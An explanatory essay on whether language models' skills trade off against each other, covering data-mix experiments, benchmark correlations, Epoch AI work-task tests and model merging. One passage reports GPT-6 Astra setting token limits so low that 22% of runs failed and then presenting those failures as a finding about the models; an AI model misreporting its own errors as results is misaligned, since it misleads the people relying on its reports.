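This is good evidence that a developer with a fixed training budget has to choose between skills, but it doesn't show that the models ran out of capacity. Suppose code makes up 20% of the training text and mathematics 10%. If the code is removed and the total amount of text stays the same, every other kind of text grows by a quarter, so mathematics rises to 12.5%. The model without code may be better at mathematics because it trained on more of it. One could test this by adding code while keeping the amount of mathematics the same, and training for longer. If the model still got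 worse at mathematics, a smaller amount of mathematics in training could not be the reason.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) came close to this with two much smaller models, each with 86 million parameters. One was pretrained on web text and the other on code, and both then had the same 800 steps of mathematics training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26.

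The model that started with web text lagged mostly because it learned more slowly. Further 600-step runs began before each model's accuracy had jumped and left out a random part of the data. In these runs, it solved about 130 problems on average, and the other model solved about 160. Testing models at only one point in training can make a difference in learning speed look like a limit on what a model can learn.

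So training on code can improve a model's mathematical ability when the code replaces web text, and reduce it when the code replaces some of the mathematical data. The two experiments don't contradict each other, though they differ too much in scale and difficulty for a close comparison.

The kind of code matters as well. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier studies found that code helps reasoning in general, and that one got the best overall results when code made up about a quarter of the text. But that study counted formats such as Markdown as code, and Markdown files are often written explanations. Zhao and colleagues think worked reasoning in such files explains much of the benefit.

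They tested the idea by changing the mathematics in the model's training data. A simple classifier, trained to tell code from other text, picked out the mathematical documents with the most visible structure, such as numbered steps and separate cases. The researchers replaced some of the ordinary mathematics with these documents, without increasing the total. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.6%, with the largest gains on hard problems, while programming scores fell by only about 1%. School mathematics scores fell by 6.3%, so the change still weakened some skills, but much less than the first experiment would suggest.

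Better data can improve both mathematics and programming. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a collection of mathematical web pages that preserves the formulas and code snippets earlier collections often mangled. After 300 billion tokens, a model trained with it scored 9.6 points higher on competition mathematics and 3.0 points higher on a programming test than a model trained with a competing collection. The paper attributes the programming gain to the code snippets, which appeared in about 4.3 million of the documents.

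Choosing better text of the same kind could not have helped this much if capacity were the main limit in these experiments, because cleaner data doesn't give a network more units. It can make the same features easier to learn, which saves training time.

### A developer's own explanation

In January 2026, a developer told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, users had called GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read". Altman agreed that the writing was worse and said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He said it had "limited bandwidth" and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

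Futurism's *Regression to Mean* cited Altman's admission in asking whether leading models can keep improving at everything at once. His words don't support that worry well. By "bandwidth" he seems to have meant his staff's time, and he promised that later versions of GPT-5 would write better than GPT-4.5. He probably wouldn't have promised that if he thought the model had no room for both good writing and its other skills.

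A chief executive may not know the cause, or may prefer an explanation that sounds easy to fix. Heavy training on code and mathematics could have overwritten some of the model's ability to write well, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that from neglect. If replaying writing examples during the same training restored the writing without hurting the coding, OpenAI could at least rule out a shortage of capacity.

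### Why good models are good at most things

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but their skills could still compete. The models in such comparisons differ enormously in size and training compute, and increasing either improves all skills. These differences can hide a trade-off between, for example, coding and mathematics, which would otherwise appear as a high score on one and a low score on the other.

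Let a model's mathematics score be g + s and its coding score g − s. Here g is the general level that its budget allows, and s is how far its developer favored mathematics. Among models with the same budget, g is fixed and every point gained in mathematics costs a point in coding. Across all models, if g and s are unrelated, the correlation between the two scores is

(variance of g − variance of s) / (variance of g + variance of s).

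If the standard deviation is 10 points for g and 3 points for s, the correlation is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83. Models' scores can therefore have a strong positive correlation even when there is a perfect trade-off.

Comparing only models with equal budgets would be fairer, but it could still hide a trade-off that each developer faces, because a developer with cleaner data could do better at both skills.

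Models with similar overall scores can differ in specific skills. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable's 167.

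These gaps are small. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, which differs from its other published score by as much as the two models' scores differ from each other. But the weakness in software engineering appeared again in the next version, on a different benchmark. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. If the benchmark had included more software tasks, another model might have come first.

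The gap can be much wider on real work. Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own employees do, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and counts how many of the requirements for an employee's work they meet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

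Comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's can't show whether whatever raised GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark scores also made it worse at the work tasks. The two companies' models differ in size, data and training methods, and Anthropic may have put more effort into this kind of work.

The previous round of the test also counts against a trade-off. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found in October that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the gap opened because Anthropic's model improved while OpenAI's stayed the same, so there is no sign that OpenAI's model traded a skill away.

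Another reason for caution is that the October round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A measured gap of 17 points would then probably reflect a real difference, but the true gap could easily be 10 or 24.

Epoch's reports suggest that the index fails to measure judgment. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, and then reported these failures as a finding about the models. A high score in mathematics probably doesn't cause that kind of mistake, though it does little to prevent it.

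### Combining specialists

Another way to look for competition is to train specialists separately and then combine them. This is called model merging. Several copies of one pretrained model each learn a different task, and each copy ends up with its own change to the weights. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the changes, the simplest good method, task arithmetic, uses

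merged weights = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + …),

with λ tuned to give the best results. The merged model is the same size as one specialist. If one specialist raised a weight by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.3, the sum leaves it where it was, and both lose that change.

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that, beyond a certain point, better specialist models make a worse merged model. They trained image models on eight tasks and language models on seven, for different numbers of steps, and then merged them. The table gives average accuracy in percent. TIES is a merging method that drops small weight changes and those whose direction most specialists disagree with.

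| Specialists | Training steps | Alone | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 256 | 88.4 | 72.7 | 75.8 |
| Images | 2,048 | 90.0 | 69.8 | 73.8 |
| Language | 256 | 78.2 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Language | 2,048 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 72.2 |

The harm was greater when the specialists were trained with LoRA. For image models merged with TIES, accuracy fell from 66.9% after 128 training steps to 50.7% after 2,048. Larger models showed the same pattern, up to 3 billion parameters, the largest size the team tried. When whole models were trained, plain averaging of the weights was the only merging method that did not get worse with longer training, but it did poorly throughout.

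Horoi and colleagues traced the problem to a small number of difficult examples. The models learned the easy ones almost at once. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the remaining loss, so the rest of the training consisted largely of memorizing them. These images are unusual in ways that are irrelevant to other tasks, and the weight changes that fit them increasingly conflicted between specialists. More than half of the images that the specialists got right but the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%.

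Leaving out the hard examples made the merged models worse, so some of what the specialists learned from those examples was useful. Stopping training earlier worked better. The team stopped training each language specialist once its accuracy on separate test questions no longer improved, after 485 steps on average. These specialists were about as accurate as those trained for 2,048 steps (82.3% against 82.0%), but merging them by task arithmetic gave 75.0% accuracy instead of 70.1%.

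Merging directly tests whether separately learned skills fit together, but it is a poor test of capacity. Plain averaging of the image specialists never scored above 65.9%, while a more careful method reached 84.6% with a network of the same size, so most of the loss from averaging must have come from how the changes were combined. The failure is closer to overwriting than to a lack of capacity, since no specialist was trained on examples of the others' tasks.

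Some of the harm from overtraining remains even when the specialists' changes are not added together. Horoi and colleagues also kept LoRA specialists as separate modules in one larger model, with a router that chose between them, and trained the whole model on all the tasks. Models built from overtrained specialists still ended about 2% less accurate than those built from specialists whose training had stopped early.
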